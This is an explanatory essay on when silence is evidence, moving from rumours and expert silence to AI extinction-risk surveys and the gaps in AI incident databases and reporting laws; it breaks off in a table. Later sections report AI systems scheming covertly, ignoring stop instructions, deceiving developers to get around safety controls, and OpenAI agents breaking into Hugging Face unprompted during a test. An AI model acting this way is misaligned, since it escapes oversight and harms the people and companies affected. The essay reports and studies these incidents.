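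In 1997, the World Health Organisation set up a network to monitor rumours so that it could learn of possible outbreaks before official data were available. It can use a rumour without believing it, because a report with the wrong disease but the right village still shows where to look. Someone who hears a surprising claim can likewise often check it before believing or dismissing it.

The number of people repeating a rumour is a poor guide to its truth, because they may all be relying on one witness. It is an especially poor guide online, where strangers usually have no reputation to lose, unlike a neighbour who will see you again next week. Cardiff University cites a study in which false stories reached up to 100,000 people while true ones reached about 1,000.

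### Weighing a report against silence

Bayes' theorem can combine what a speaker says with what everyone else has not said. If the speaker decides whether to talk independently of whether the other sources do, then:

odds of *p* afterwards = odds of *p* before × *L* × (1 − *c*)

Here *L* is how many times more likely the speaker is to say *p* if *p* is true than if *p* is false, and *c* applies only to the other sources.

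Suppose Nadia, who works at a water treatment plant, tells her neighbour Owen at eight in the morning that dangerous bacteria have got into the town's supply. Owen would have put the chance of this at 1 in 1,000. If it is true, there is an even chance that Nadia would tell him. If it is false, the chance that she would say it that morning, as a joke or because she had misread a laboratory sheet, is perhaps 1 in 10,000. So *L* is 5,000, and her word alone raises the odds from 1:999 to about 5:1, a probability of 83%. The increase is this large because even careless people rarely say such a thing for no reason.

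Owen has had no text message from the water company, which has promised to warn every household. At eight in the morning there has hardly been time for one to arrive, so *c* is perhaps 0.3, and the probability that Nadia's story is true falls only to 78%. He should believe her. By the evening there is still no message and nothing on the local radio. If *c* is now 0.95, the odds are about 1:4, and the probability is 20%. After another day without news, with *c* at 0.99, it is about 5%. Nadia is no less honest than before, but if her story were true, Owen would very probably have heard it from somebody else by now.

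Even after a day's silence, Nadia's report leaves the claim more probable than Owen first thought if *L* is greater than 1/(1 − *c*), which is 20 when *c* is 0.95. Her *L* is well above that, since her report leaves the claim at 20%, two hundred times his starting figure. To make the claim more likely than not, *L* would have to be about 20,000. A stranger at the bus stop who "heard it from someone" might have an *L* of 10. After the same silence, that would leave the claim half as likely as Owen first thought, and he could fairly say that he would have heard.

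The result depends heavily on how much Owen trusts the company. Suppose he thinks there is one chance in five that its managers would hold back a warning for several days. Then *c* in the evening is 0.76 instead of 0.95, and the probability that the water is contaminated is about 55% instead of 20%. So if Nadia, who is in a position to know, tells him that her manager has ordered the staff to wait for a second test, her report could regain most of its force. The same explanation from the stranger would count for very little, since anyone with a false story can add that somebody is hiding the truth.

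If a second employee tells Owen about the bacteria, he should ask how she found out. If she heard it from Nadia, he has learned almost nothing new, but if she tested a different sample, he can multiply the odds again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple example of such a check, in which a postcard from Joan in Arkansas makes a hearer depend far less on what Mary told him.

Owen also has to decide what to drink. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* argues that some arguments from ignorance are cogent even when people would not necessarily know if the claim were true. "Nobody has shown that the water is safe, so treat it as unsafe" may be one of them. It gives Owen a good reason to boil the water even on the second evening, when the chance of contamination is down to 5%, though it would be a bad reason to believe that the water was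 contaminated.

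## When experts say nothing

Physicists answer few of the letters they get from strangers who believe they have disproved Einstein. Someone who finds one of these disproofs online usually can't see what is wrong with it and won't find a physicist's reply. He may reject it anyway, thinking that physicists would have dealt with it by now if there were anything in it. Owen relied on a company's promise to text him a warning about his tap water, but physicists have made this reader no promise.

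### Whether experts must answer everyone

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people can be sure of a belief only if others are free to attack it. The philosopher Ava Thomas Wright applied this argument to science in 2021. As Levy (2026) explains in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, Wright thinks scientists can establish a claim from the evidence without debating it in public. Lay people can't follow that evidence, so they can know the claim only by trusting scientists, and they need some assurance that scientists can answer any objection that might undermine it. Because lay people can't tell which objections those are, Wright concludes that censoring any objection, even a flat-earther's, would leave the public without good grounds for trust.

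Hrishikesh Joshi went further in 2025. As Levy reports his argument, experts have to reply publicly even to poor objections, because their ability to answer is no use to people who never see them do it. Joshi thinks experts need these replies too, because each of them is an expert on very little. A climatologist who models clouds has to trust the people who date ice cores, and she may be no better than a journalist at spotting a bad argument about ice. So if experts ignore poor objections, almost everybody loses knowledge of almost everything outside their own specialty.

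A rule that experts must answer every objection would take up a great deal of their time. Anyone can invent an objection in a minute that takes a specialist a week to answer properly, and then invent another just as quickly.

Levy replies that public answers wouldn't solve the problem, because a reader who can't judge objections can't judge the answers to them either. If Joshi is right about what trust requires, then, nobody can ever have it. This seems a little too strong. A reader can check whether the study an expert cites exists, or whether other specialists took her side, and Levy himself allows that lay people can judge experts by their track records and by how they argue. So a public answer is some evidence, though probably too little to justify trust in science on its own.

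Levy thinks lay people can rely on "if that were a good objection, it would have been appropriately addressed by now" instead of Goldberg's "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now". They would still be no better able than Victoria's twin to tell from the inside whether their trust is well placed. Levy admits that this won't satisfy Mill, Wright or Joshi.

### Levy's three premises

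To rely on that thought, he says, a person must be justified in believing three things:

1. If the objection were worth addressing, experts would have addressed it.
2. If it were good enough to change expert opinion, it would have changed it.
3. If it had changed expert opinion, I would have heard by now.

Suppose a man watches a video arguing that extra carbon dioxide can't warm the planet because the gas already absorbs all the heat it can. The argument is more than a century old, and climate scientists answered it decades ago, but he doesn't know that. He can still reason, without finding the answer, that scientists would have looked at such an obvious point, that they would have dropped their forecasts if it were right, and that "scientists give up on global warming" would have been on every front page. Levy adds that even strong evidence that nobody had answered an objection would not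 weaken the reasoning of someone who holds these three beliefs with good reason, since experts don't bother with worthless objections.

Experts have to come across an objection before they can judge it, so objections must circulate at least among experts. Levy thinks this is compatible with some censorship, because social media companies could remove an argument that experts had already considered and rejected. He may be too relaxed about that, because a rule that keeps an argument off social media may also make specialists nervous about taking it up. A good argument would then be less likely to have changed their minds.

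The belief that news of a change would arrive is the one that depends on the press, and Levy gives two examples of its limits. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, estimates how much the world will warm if carbon dioxide doubles. Levy imagines a video claiming that the right range is 2.45 to 3.98 degrees Celsius, rather than the IPCC's 2.5 to 4. He couldn't dismiss it by saying he would have heard about it, because no newspaper would report such a small revision. Nor could he dismiss a video that dated the eruption of the Santorini volcano to around 2500 BCE instead of between 1627 and 1600 BCE. A shift of nine centuries would be big news among Aegean archaeologists, but most other people might never learn of it.

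He is reassured that these are details and obscure topics. Coverage still protects the broad outlines of beliefs that matter to public policy, which is where he thinks people need it. That is fair for global warming but less reassuring for hazards in general, because a danger usually becomes important to public policy only after specialists have found it, publicised it and argued about it for some time. Until then, coverage protects beliefs about it no better than beliefs about the date of the Santorini eruption.

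### From "reliable" to "would have answered"

Levy argues that experts would address good objections and change their minds in response. If they didn't, their opinions wouldn't reflect all the available evidence, and nobody would be justified in thinking them reliable. So anyone who is justified in trusting experts is also justified in believing that they deal with good objections.

A field can be right nearly all the time while ignoring every objection it gets. Suppose it accepts 1,000 claims, of which 990 are true, and its members never read their critics. Someone who believes all 1,000 will be wrong about only 1% of them. But if somebody raised a good objection to each of the ten false claims, the experts would ignore all ten objections. Their silence about an objection is therefore no evidence that it is wrong, despite their good record.

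Levy could say that such a field isn't reliable in his sense. To judge that, people need to know how the field's members treat objections, which they can't learn from a long list of true statements. They often have some idea of this for an old field. Physicists win prizes for overturning accepted theories, and geologists who had laughed at continental drift accepted it within about a decade once there was evidence from the sea floor.

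A young field has few such episodes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of attempts to predict when AI will match people across most intellectual work, notes that experts on AI necessarily have no track record of predicting this. The record that does exist looks unsteady. In a survey that has run since 2016, researchers estimated the year by which there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, the typical answer was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Researchers who bring a date forward by twelve years in one year are certainly responding to something, as Levy requires, but their earlier estimates can't have been worth much. The 2024 respondents also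 put the automation of every occupation at 2098, 56 years after their date for machines being able to do every task, and the survey team couldn't fully explain the gap.

When experts are divided, it can also be unclear whether an objection has changed expert opinion. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) recounts that the researchers who answered the 2023 survey put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or something comparably bad, anywhere from 0% to 100%. An objection in such a field might persuade half the experts and leave the rest unmoved. A layman could decide that only the unmoved half are real experts and conclude that the objection was wrong, but he would be making the churchgoer's mistake of choosing his witnesses by what they say.

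### Why an expert may be quiet

The philosophers are arguing about experts who ignore objections to something they have already said, but experts may never have said anything about a hazard. One may be silent because she hasn't looked for it, and another because he looked and found nothing. A third may half suspect that it exists but think it is outside his field, and a fourth may fear what her colleagues would think. Only the silence of the expert who looked and found nothing is a reason to believe that the hazard is absent.

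In about 1930 refrigerator makers began to replace their poisonous coolants with chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which chemists had found to be neither toxic nor flammable. James Lovelock found CFCs all over the Atlantic in the early 1970s and wrote in 1973 that their presence was "no conceivable hazard". The following year Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that the gases would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone there. Anyone who had suggested this in 1970 would have faced forty years of silence from chemists who knew a great deal about CFCs. But those chemists had tested for toxicity and flammability, and hardly anyone had asked where the gas went after it leaked. That was a question for people who studied the upper atmosphere, and they had no particular interest in refrigerators.

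Experts sometimes say nothing out of courtesy, because the question belongs to another field. Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert in one field passes judgment on another, and scientists who dislike it in others try not to do it themselves. This restraint is a problem when a hazard lies between two fields and the experts in each leave it to the other.

A formula shows how little the number of silent experts matters. Suppose *n* experts have independently looked for a hazard. If it is real, each has a chance *d* of finding it and, having found it, a chance *s* of saying so. Then the chance that at least one of them would have spoken is:

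1 − (1 − *d* × *s*)ⁿ

If five experts have looked, *d* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.8, the chance is about 0.92, so their silence is strong evidence. If only one has looked, the chance is 0.4. If nobody has, it is zero, whether the field has a hundred members or ten thousand. Fear lowers *s*. If each of the five experts would speak up only one time in five, the chance falls from 0.92 to about 0.41. If all five used the same test, and that test can't detect the hazard, the chance is zero.

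There is evidence that scientists hold back. In 2007 the climate scientist James Hansen complained that his colleagues were too reticent about how far the sea might rise if the ice sheets broke up. He recalled that after the glaciologist John Mercer warned about the West Antarctic ice sheet in 1978, researchers who called the warning alarmist seemed to do better. This is one scientist's impression of his field. In 2021 *Nature* surveyed 321 scientists who had spoken to the media about COVID-19, and 15% reported receiving death threats. Those attacked most often were also the most likely to say it had affected their willingness to talk to journalists again. Scientists with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond, so the true share who received death threats is probably lower, but *s* is plainly below 1 for some subjects.

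In Joshi, in *The Epistemic Significance of Social Pressure*, the pressure itself becomes a reason for doubt.

He argues that when people have social reasons not to share evidence against a belief, everyone should hold the belief less firmly, because the evidence they have seen is probably a one-sided selection. This applies whichever view people are afraid to express. Two critics of research on existential risk (dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future) wrote in *Democratising Risk* that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish their own paper and whether funders would then turn them down. So before relying on a field's silence, it is worth finding out which opinion its members are punished for expressing.

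### AI researchers have not been silent

Experts have warned that AI could destroy humanity, though people sometimes dismiss the idea by saying that experts would have warned us. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes how others at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind then spoke up. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher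 Paul Christiano said publicly that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate.

According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Coxon also claimed that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express more fear in private. This is the word of one former employee who was angry with both companies. If he is right, though, anyone who judged the industry's worry from its interviews before September would have underestimated it.

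People who volunteer a warning are not a fair sample of their field. The audience at a public event at Harvard answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. On average, the audience put the chance of extinction or something similar at 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend, and partly to changes in the question and the two years between the surveys.

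The latest large survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, is a better guide to ordinary opinion. According to Portfolio, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed those they had invited by mistake. They answered in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. Asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", they gave a median of 10% and an average of 18.3%. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% at 25% or more.

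The median rose from 5% to 10% in a year, but the average rose by only about two points. People like round numbers, so a small change in opinion can move the median a long way. If 51% say 10% or more, the median is only just 10%, and it would have dropped below 10% if a few dozen people had answered 5% instead.

Nine in ten of the researchers didn't reply to the survey, and their silence is hard to interpret. Roughly 760 people, about 4% of the addresses, are known to have put the chance at 10% or more. That doesn't mean the other 96% aren't worried, because most people who ignore a survey are simply busy. The organisers think researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less.

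In another study, more than 4,000 AI researchers answered an open question about their concerns, and only 3% named existential risk as the main one. The comparison is rough because the samples and methods differ, but it suggests that many researchers who would put the danger at 10% if asked would not bring it up themselves. A reader who saw only the open answers might well have concluded that hardly any researchers took the risk seriously.

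Opinions on what to do are just as mixed. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% of researchers would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, and 34% if it developed more slowly. 83% were seriously concerned about AI spreading false information, and 46% about powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

The sceptics include people as eminent as those giving the warnings. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has called the fear of AI taking over the world preposterous. He argues that language models learn from text and have little grasp of the physical world, so making them larger won't bring them to human-level intelligence. He also argues that humans wish to dominate because we evolved as social animals, and that intelligence alone wouldn't give a machine the same wish. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has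 argued for years that these models fail unpredictably on anything too different from what they learned in training. He still wants strict regulation, and in 2023 he signed a call for a pause in development.

The shortening forecasts count against LeCun's first argument, at least as a claim about how soon machines will match people. But researchers haven't abandoned it. In a small survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026, 52.4% thought that human-level AI would need a fundamental breakthrough, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. In the same survey, 63.7% thought it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* argues more carefully that programs which can already modify and test their own code do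 not by themselves show that progress will speed up further progress.

LeCun's argument about the wish to dominate doesn't depend on speed. The usual reply is that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off and to gather resources, whether or not it wants power for its own sake. LeCun has heard this reply many times and rejects it. So each side has answered the other's objections in public, as Joshi would like, but a reader who can't judge the arguments still sees two groups of distinguished people who disagree. Levy predicted this when he said that seeing the answers wouldn't be enough.

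In *Will AI really lead to human extinction?*, Kohout (2026), who spent years building and researching AI, tries to explain the warnings by the beliefs that pervade the technology industry. If many of the people who are worried got the idea from the same friends and books, their warnings are less independent than they look, like ten newspapers printing the same press release. That would make the warnings weaker evidence but not wrong, and sceptics have their own circles too. Either way, people who have heard the warnings can't argue that AI isn't dangerous because they would have heard if it were, so they need some other reason.

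### A hazard that few have studied

Expert silence is weaker evidence against a danger that only a handful of people could have noticed. Suppose a nurse in Eritrea tells her cousin abroad that popular chatbots give dangerous advice about medicine doses when people ask in Tigrinya, which several million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The cousin reads a lot about AI and has never seen this mentioned. He knows that thousands of researchers work on chatbot safety, so he is inclined to think one of them would have noticed.

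Hardly any experts would have tested a chatbot's medical answers in Tigrinya. Most don't read the language, and the few who do may never have asked a chatbot about medicine. Engineers and pharmacists may each think that checking the doses is the other's job. Fear probably plays little part, since finding mistakes in Tigrinya is unlikely to get anyone fired. A researcher who tested the answers and found them safe might not have published the result, and someone who hears nothing can't tell her silence from that of experts who never checked.

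As a guess, there is a 0.3 chance that anybody has tested such advice in Tigrinya, a 0.9 chance that the test would have found the problem if it exists, a 0.7 chance that the tester would have published, and a 0.5 chance that the cousin would have seen the result. Multiplying these gives a coverage probability *c* of about 0.09. Language models tend to do worse in languages with little text online, so the cousin might have given the claim a 30% chance before thinking about what he had read. The silence lowers that to 28%. For the same claim about English, which dozens of teams test all the time, *c* might be 0.9, and the silence would lower 30% to about 4%.

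Surveys of experts don't help much with a danger like this. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 272 experts who rated 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. They thought that if the world carried on as usual, 18 of the 24 had more than a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe within five years, such as a million deaths or losses of over $100 billion. But a list of 24 risks has to use broad categories. The experts could rate "false information" highly without any of them thinking about a wrong dose in Tigrinya, so the cousin can't infer anything from the survey's not mentioning one.

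He would learn far more from a small test. A pharmacist who speaks the language could ask a chatbot 200 questions about doses in a day or two. If one answer in fifty were dangerous, she would have less than a 2% chance of getting 200 safe ones. If only one in 200 were dangerous, she would miss the problem more than a third of the time. Until somebody does this, the cousin could write to one of the few people who study language models in Tigrinya and ask whether anyone has tried. If the reply were "not that I know of," he would at least know that the experts were silent because they hadn't looked.

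## What AI incident databases and reporting rules leave out

The cousin who heard that chatbots give dangerous advice about medicine doses in Tigrinya could also search a public database of AI incidents. Several are free, and together they hold thousands of entries. If he finds nothing about Tigrinya, the nurse could still be right. Perhaps nobody has been harmed yet, so there is no incident to record, or somebody has been harmed but the news never reached the database.

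### Dangers that have not hurt anyone yet

A chatbot that gives wrong doses is a hazard from the day its maker releases it, but an incident happens only when somebody asks about a dose, gets a wrong answer, acts on it and falls ill. Suppose 2,000 people a year ask about doses in Tigrinya, one answer in 200 is dangerous, and one in twenty of the people who get a dangerous answer is harmed. That makes one injury every two years on average. Even if every injury were recorded in a database immediately, there would be about a 60% chance that the database contained none after the first year.

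The accident record of the space shuttle misled people in the same way. The shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew. On the 25th flight, in January 1986, hot gas leaked past a rubber seal in one of Challenger's booster rockets, and all seven people on board died. Even if each flight had a one-in-ten chance of failing, there would still have been an 8% chance of 24 safe flights, so the clean record couldn't rule out that the shuttle was very dangerous. The useful evidence was in the boosters that engineers had recovered from the sea after earlier flights, where hot gas had damaged some of the seals.

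The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that runs one of the AI incident databases, draws the same distinction. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes its definitions, which count injuries, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of people's rights as incidents.

The OECD's database held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted them in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. A hazard gets onto the list only after a news article has described it, and the OECD doesn't test chatbots to find hazards that reporters have missed.

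### Databases made from news

The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit group, depends on people who send in reports. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had sent 84% of its 5,866 submissions. Most of these contributors come across an article about an incident and pass it on, though some set up keyword alerts or use translation software to search the foreign press. Editors, who decide which reports describe the same event, had recorded 1,460 incidents. People also compile the AIAAIC Repository by hand.

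The OECD's monitor is mostly automatic. Software takes in groups of related articles from a news service, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and irrelevant stories. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* reported that the monitor grew by about 330 reports a month in 2025. Some of those reports are duplicates, because the software groups articles only if they appear within about four days of each other. For example, a death in March and the lawsuit about it in October can become two entries.

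Whether someone finds an incident can depend on which database they search. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed children or plausibly could have, of which 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Each incident is counted under one source, so the two smaller databases may hold more of them than these figures show, but a parent who searched only the AI Incident Database would probably miss most of them.

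Searching all three databases adds less than it seems to, because they all rely mainly on the press, which favors sudden, dramatic stories. If the cousin has already searched the news and found nothing, finding nothing in the databases adds very little evidence.

This also makes it hard to estimate how many incidents the databases miss. Epidemiologists sometimes estimate the number of unknown cases by comparing two lists. Suppose one list has 100 incidents, another has 80, and 40 are on both. The second list includes 40% of the first, so if the lists are independent, it probably includes about 40% of all incidents. The total would then be about 200. The two lists together have 140, so about 60 would be on neither.

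Now suppose both lists come from the same newspapers and share 72 incidents. The same calculation gives a total of about 111, with only three missing from both lists, no matter how many incidents the newspapers didn't report. Kolomiiets (2026) merged aviation records from 128 sources in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* and similarly declined to make such an estimate, because the collections that might have served as an independent list were already part of the merged one.

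### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters an incident must pass to get into a public database. For example, a mother in Asmara, Eritrea, might give her son the dose a chatbot recommended, and he might fall ill.

A harm can enter an incident database only if it is detectable, and a boy who is sick for one night may seem to have an ordinary fever. Somebody has to recognise that an AI system was at fault, which a doctor won't do unless the mother mentions the chatbot. Somebody has to record what happened, and the record has to survive. It must then reach a person who reports it, which is unlikely in a country whose government closed all the private newspapers in 2001. A contributor or software has to pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident.

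The chances of passing each filter multiply, as they do in the coverage probability *c*, so an incident with a 0.9 chance at each of the six has only a 53% chance of getting into the database. For the boy in Asmara, 0.5, 0.1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 seem generous guesses, and they give about one chance in 2,000. If twenty children had fallen ill this way, the chance that the database held any of them would be about 1%. The cousin thought the nurse's claim was 28% likely before his search, and he should still think so afterwards.

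According to Mengesha and colleagues, an incident is likely to be recorded if it is acute, dramatic and obviously about AI, and if the victim speaks English and has the means to complain. Their examples are an American chatbot whose shocking answer spreads online until the company has to comment, and a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates.

People who know the AI incident databases well give a middling chance of being recorded to cases of biased software that come out through lawsuits, and to incidents connected with terrorism, which governments may suppress. Their example of an incident unlikely to be recorded is a credit-scoring program that marks down everyone in certain postcodes, in a country where few people speak English. No single applicant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the program without anyone having identified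 the pattern. These estimates are judgements, not measurements.

They did make one numerical comparison. They searched the OECD's monitor for American conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. After removing duplicates and general articles, they found one distinct case for 2024 and three for 2025. They also estimated the total from ChatGPT's user numbers, OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and its published results on how often its models respond badly. This gave about 2.4 million conversations with bad responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

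The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because it assumes people use every chatbot the way they use ChatGPT. Also, the cases in the monitor were deaths and injuries, which are much rarer than bad answers. Even so, nobody could have guessed from one case and then three whether there had been four thousand bad conversations or four million.

### Searching where reporters don't look

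One way to find incidents that the press ignores is to look for complaints about them. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) tried this for what they call "scheming", a kind of failure that rarely makes the news, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its users or makers don't share. They also counted related behaviour, such as ignoring an instruction to stop.

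The researchers collected posts on X, formerly Twitter, from October 2025 to March 2026. A post qualified if it mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting either scheming or a strong reaction such as shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. This gave 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model, instructed to keep doubtful posts, discarded those that clearly had nothing to do with scheming, which left 183,420. A stronger model then read each remaining post and its screenshots and scored it from 0 to 9. A 5 meant that the evidence was clear and an innocent explanation was less plausible than scheming. The model gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more, and merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

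The AI Incident Database had captured only a small fraction of the 698 incidents, though it's hard to say how many of them were real. Screenshots can be fake, and a user may mistake a plain error for deceit. The researchers told the model to assume an ordinary error when in doubt, but they did not measure how often it was wrong about the posts it accepted. They tested it on 52 posts chosen to include both good examples and irrelevant ones. It agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). That is reassuring about the scoring, but the experts saw only the same posts and screenshots, so their agreement doesn't show that the incidents happened. Checking a random fifty of the 698 with the people who posted them would give better evidence.

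The total also depends on the cutoff score the researchers chose. About three quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, so a cutoff of 6 would have reduced the count to 182. And the method can find only what users notice and choose to post, so it will miss the mother in Asmara and a programmer whose employer forbids her to share her screen.

### What companies tell their investors

Companies know things about their own systems that reporters and users can't see. In the United States, publicly traded companies must tell investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would think important. Their filings are public, and they can face lawsuits for misleading statements. So an investor might think that if a company's AI had seriously harmed anyone, the company would have mentioned it in its filings.

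In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, a preregistered study, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) tested whether companies tell investors about their AI incidents. Of 1,389 entries in the AI Incident Database from 2019 to 2026, they found 307 that involved 21 US-listed companies. For each one, they read the company's filings over the next twelve months and noted the most specific relevant statement. Companies described the incident itself in four of the 307 cases and mentioned only a directly related legal consequence in three more. In the other 300, they gave general warnings about the same technology or kind of harm, or said nothing.

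Even when an incident was already public, the filings had about a 2% chance of disclosing it. That doesn't mean the companies broke the law, since one chatbot's cruel answer, or even one injury, may not affect the value of a company as large as Alphabet, which owns Google.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) asked whether companies had at least warned of the type of risk each incident involved. They gathered 9,001 incidents from the three databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies, and used language models to sort both into the same 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, they had the company's filings from both before and after the incident. In half of these, the company had not mentioned that type of risk before or after.

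Companies had disclosed the type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as false answers and security holes, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. When Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die in November 2024, for example, Alphabet's filings had already warned about that sort of output. In the same month, changes to Google's search system cut the traffic of independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, a type of risk that Alphabet's filings did not mention before or afterwards.

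To check whether companies that list many risks might produce this gap by chance, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents a thousand times. Based on the shuffled data, companies would be expected to have warned in advance about 29% of the harms to society, but they had warned about only 1%. The most likely explanation is that nobody in particular can sue over such harms, so they cost the company little.

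Disclosure has improved by this measure, with the share of incidents whose type never appeared in the filings falling from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But a warning that AI "may produce inaccurate output" is easy to add and doesn't show whether an incident has happened. The companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

Both studies began with incidents that had already reached a database, so they can't show how companies treat incidents that no outsider knows about. They also leave out companies without publicly traded shares, such as OpenAI, which was involved in more of the recorded incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

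### Who has to report

The European Union has the broadest reporting rules. Its AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to choose job applicants, to tell national authorities about serious incidents. Makers have 15 days from learning of an incident, ten if somebody has died, and two if it has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report to the EU's AI Office. However, The National Law Review reported that a law amending the Act, which took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. For now, the reports should come mostly from makers of general-purpose models.

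Under the Act, an incident is serious if, for example, it causes a death or serious harm to someone's health. Mengesha and colleagues argue that this definition leaves out many harms that anyone using common sense would call serious. The reports also go to officials, who have no duty to publish them.

California's law, in force since January 2026, applies only to developers of the largest models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if someone is killed or injured as a result. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, meaning a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or do more than $1 billion of damage. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls,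 if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. California officials said the breach fell below the state's reporting threshold. This is unsurprising given the law's definitions, since nobody was injured and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. Yet hundreds of AI agents had attacked a real company without anyone telling them to. If developers needn't report an event like that, the absence of reports under California's law is weak evidence that they have their models under control.

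New York will have a similar law from January 2027. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that specifically required anyone to report AI incidents. The United States has no general federal duty to report them, though some regulators cover AI within their own industries. For instance, makers and operators of automated cars must report serious crashes to the federal road safety agency, which publishes the data.

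Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a campaign by The Future Society, a non-profit, for a national database to which companies would report AI incidents, as airlines and medical device makers already report theirs. MITRE, another non-profit, has run a website since April 2025 where companies can report attacks on their AI systems in confidence. This should help participating companies learn from one another. But confidential reports don't reach the public, so someone who has heard of no attacks is no better able to tell whether any have happened.

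### What aviation manages

Aviation has the sort of system that campaigners would like for AI. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international flying, countries are supposed to investigate accidents and publish a final report on each. But only 57% of 269 accidents between 2018 and 2023 had a final report, according to a working paper that industry groups submitted to ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency. *Infographic*, from the pilots' association IFALPA, puts the figure at 63% of 203 accidents between 2019 and 2023. Some of the missing reports may still have been in progress, since investigations often take more than a year.

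As Kolomiiets points out, these percentages are shares of accidents that the industry already knew about, so they don't mean that 43% of crashes went unnoticed. An airliner has a flight plan, passengers with families, and an owner who wants it back, so someone who finds no record of a crash can be very sure there wasn't one.

Suppose an engineer reads every final report to find out whether a certain valve has ever caused an accident, and finds no mention of it. If the valve did cause one of the 269 accidents, there is at most a 57% chance that a final report would have mentioned it, and less if investigators sometimes overlook the valve. He can rely on silence even less for incidents less serious than accidents. Kolomiiets cites interviews in which pilots in Greece said that fear of blame and damage to their careers discourages them from reporting incidents.

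When a chatbot conversation goes badly wrong, even the event itself may go unnoticed, because nobody keeps a list of the conversations the chatbot was supposed to have.

### What an empty record is worth

A type of incident that has happened many times has had many chances to get into the database, so the formula for several experts applies here too. If each incident has an independent chance *r* of getting in, then after *N* incidents, *c* for "this has happened" is 1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ. The values of *r* in the table are guesses.

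| Kind of incident | *r* | *c* if it has happened once | *c* if it has happened 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
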